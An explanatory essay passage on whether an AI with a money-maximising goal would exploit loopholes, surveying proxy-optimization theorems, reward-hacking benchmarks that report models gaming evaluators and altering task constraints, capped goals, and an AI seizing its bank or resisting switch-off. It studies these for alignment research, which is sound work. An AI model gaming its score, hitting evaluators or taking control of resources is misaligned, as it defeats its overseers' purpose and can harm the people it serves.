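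An AI that loses one loophole will often look for a similar one. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes how an AI under a new restriction may choose the permitted strategy closest to the banned one, which may be just as dangerous. For example, the AI might replace Alice and Bob with two machines that it has set free.

Yampolskiy suggests that a less ambiguous language for giving machines their goals might help with such literalness. It would help with a vague word like "wealth", but "dollars divided by the published index" is already quite precise, and the AI in the example satisfies it exactly. Lawyers have a related problem because contracts can't cover every case. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose using the research on incomplete contracts to study AI goals. When a contract has a gap, a court can consider what the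 parties meant, but an AI that maximises the written goal has no reason to consider what the people who wrote it meant.

### Is this a proof or only a trend?

Six failed repairs don't prove that a seventh would fail. Some theorems are relevant, but each depends on assumptions that may not hold for money.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several good things, all of which use up limited resources. An AI maximises a score that counts only some of them. If it settles on a final state, everything the score leaves out will be at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the AI could raise the score by taking more resources from it. The paper also gives a condition under which people eventually end up arbitrarily badly off.

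In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that that second result is less general than it looks. It applies only if the neglected things can fall far enough, and it excludes any view on which there is a limit to how bad the world can get. In his example, the goodness of the world is the sum of two goods, happiness and beauty. An AI that maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This is worse than starting with 3 units of each, but slightly better than starting with 2 of each.

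Neth proposes a simpler condition. Maximising the score will eventually leave us worse off than we are now if something the score leaves out is above its minimum today, and every possible world where it is at its minimum is worse than today's. Freedom seems to meet this condition, since many people have some, and most of us would think a world without any was worse than this one, however much bread it produced.

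The argument still assumes that the AI can always convert the neglected good into a higher score. This is false of food, up to a point, because a baker who eats two and a half loaves makes more bread for the AI than one who eats two. It is probably true of freedom in a sealed settlement, because a baker who was free to leave might take the surplus with him. So there is a reasonable proof that an AI with a money goal that omits freedom will eventually destroy freedom, if it is powerful enough to reach its best outcome, but there is no proof that designers must leave freedom out of the goal.

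Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much the designers would have to specify. For a very capable AI that judges only outcomes, they prove that

information needed ≥ K ÷ a.

K grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. The other term, a, is the chance that a capable AI could bring about the easiest outcome to achieve if it tried. Dividing by a makes the requirement much larger when a is small, because designers need alternatives in case one safe outcome proves impossible. In the paper's example of an AI that maintains software, one outcome might take terabytes to describe, and the designers might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes.

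The basic theorem assumes that knowing how good one outcome is doesn't help us judge any other. This assumption fits money poorly, since we know that starvation is bad in every possible settlement. Marklund and colleagues also analyse outcomes in groups that are equally good, and argue that the requirement would still be enormous, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. They accept that designers can usually fix any particular failure once they identify it, but there are too many failures to list in advance. This is consistent with the table, but doesn't show that the table could never end.

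Some scores are also safer to maximise than others. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats a score as the true goal plus an error. In the cases it covers, maximising the score hard remains useful if extremely good outcomes are more common than extremely large errors, and can become harmful if the large errors are more common. M ÷ P is a very unsafe score by this standard, because the settlement can bake only 300 loaves a day, while the error grows without limit as P approaches zero.

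### Do current models exploit the wording of a score?

At least in tests, some AIs raise their score in ways that defeat its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested language models on tasks that required tools and offered shortcuts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never took a shortcut, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so 13.9% of the time. Some models tried to change a task's constraints. Others aimed shortcuts at the evaluator to improve their measured performance, which of these behaviours is the closest to cheating a price index.

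Training may make a large difference to how often a model takes shortcuts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, a sibling model that did not have R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts only 0.6% of the time. The paper calls this comparison suggestive, and does not conclude from differences between models that larger ones cheat more.

These results are hard to extend to money. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 games and found that a model's tendency to exploit one kind of loophole didn't predict what it would do with another. We therefore can't use a model's record on coding shortcuts to predict how it would treat a statistics office. Vending-Bench is closer to the subject because its models try to maximise a bank balance, but it tests how they run a business, not what they would do with a currency they controlled. The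 evidence makes it plausible that a trained system with a badly worded money goal would exploit it.

### Goals with a limit

The designers could instead cap how much money counts towards the AI's score. Suppose the score is 1 if the AI has at least $1 million at midnight on 31 December, and 0 otherwise. A second million adds nothing to the score, so the AI has no reason to fill the universe with ovens or computer memory.

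The cap doesn't remove every bad incentive. If honest trading gives the AI a 99.9% chance of success and taking over its bank would raise that to 99.99%, it would still prefer the takeover. But the gain is so small that even a 0.1% risk of somebody freezing its account would outweigh it. An uncapped maximiser might accept a much larger risk for the chance to issue its own dollars. The designers could reduce the incentive further by telling the AI to stop once it was 99% sure of success.

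The deadline helps too, because a settlement that takes ten years to build is useless to an AI that cares only about this December. The deadline also means the AI doesn't care what state it leaves the world in on 1 January, so a short deadline is safer than a long one.

People could also limit the AI itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, even an AI with a poorly specified goal can do better than no AI if its capabilities are limited enough. Neth considers stopping an AI as soon as its work starts to make things worse, but notes that somebody has to notice in time and that the AI has to let itself be switched off.

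These are good reasons to prefer modest goals, which are exceptions to the pattern in the table because a cap protects people without describing their freedom or welfare. But a cap would work equally well for an AI that wanted a thousand paperclips. It makes people safer by limiting how much the AI wants, not by making the AI need them to accept its money.

### Would training on profit produce a money goal?

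An AI trained to make profits might never want money for its own sake. It might instead learn to please customers, beat competitors, or follow a mixture of habits that happened to earn well. The loopholes in the table would then matter less, because the AI would not be trying to satisfy the exact wording of the goal. But the hopeful argument would no longer apply either, since it assumes that the AI wants money and therefore needs people to accept it.

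Training could turn money into an end in at least one way. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, observe that people often choose things for what they will lead to. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. A common method of learning from such choices can't distinguish wanting a thing for itself from wanting what it leads to. Money is an especially risky case, because people choose it constantly and mostly want it for what it buys.

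The paper's model shows how much harm a small mistake of this kind can do. In a version about savings, each day of saving takes away 1 unit of a person's enjoyment and pays for a day's holiday worth 20. After the holiday, they must wait 100 days on average before they can save again. Taking the holiday whenever possible gives an average of about 0.19 units a day. Suppose an AI that manages the person's life wrongly scores a day of saving at +1. It then scores 1 a day if it keeps them saving forever, compared with about 0.21 if it lets them go on holiday. The person never goes away again and loses 1 unit a day, the worst possible result. The model is deliberately simple, and its lesson applies mainly where the real reward is rare and the means to it is always available, as is often the case with money.

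### A large economy without people

An AI that valued real output would have little use for a sham market, and it might build an economy far larger than today's. But it would still have a larger surplus if it replaced human bakers with machines, because machines don't eat bread. People could keep a role in that economy if they made something that machines couldn't and the AI's goal counted it. The designers could arrange this by giving extra weight to bread baked by human hands, but that would reward the AI for keeping human bakers, and they could do that without mentioning money.
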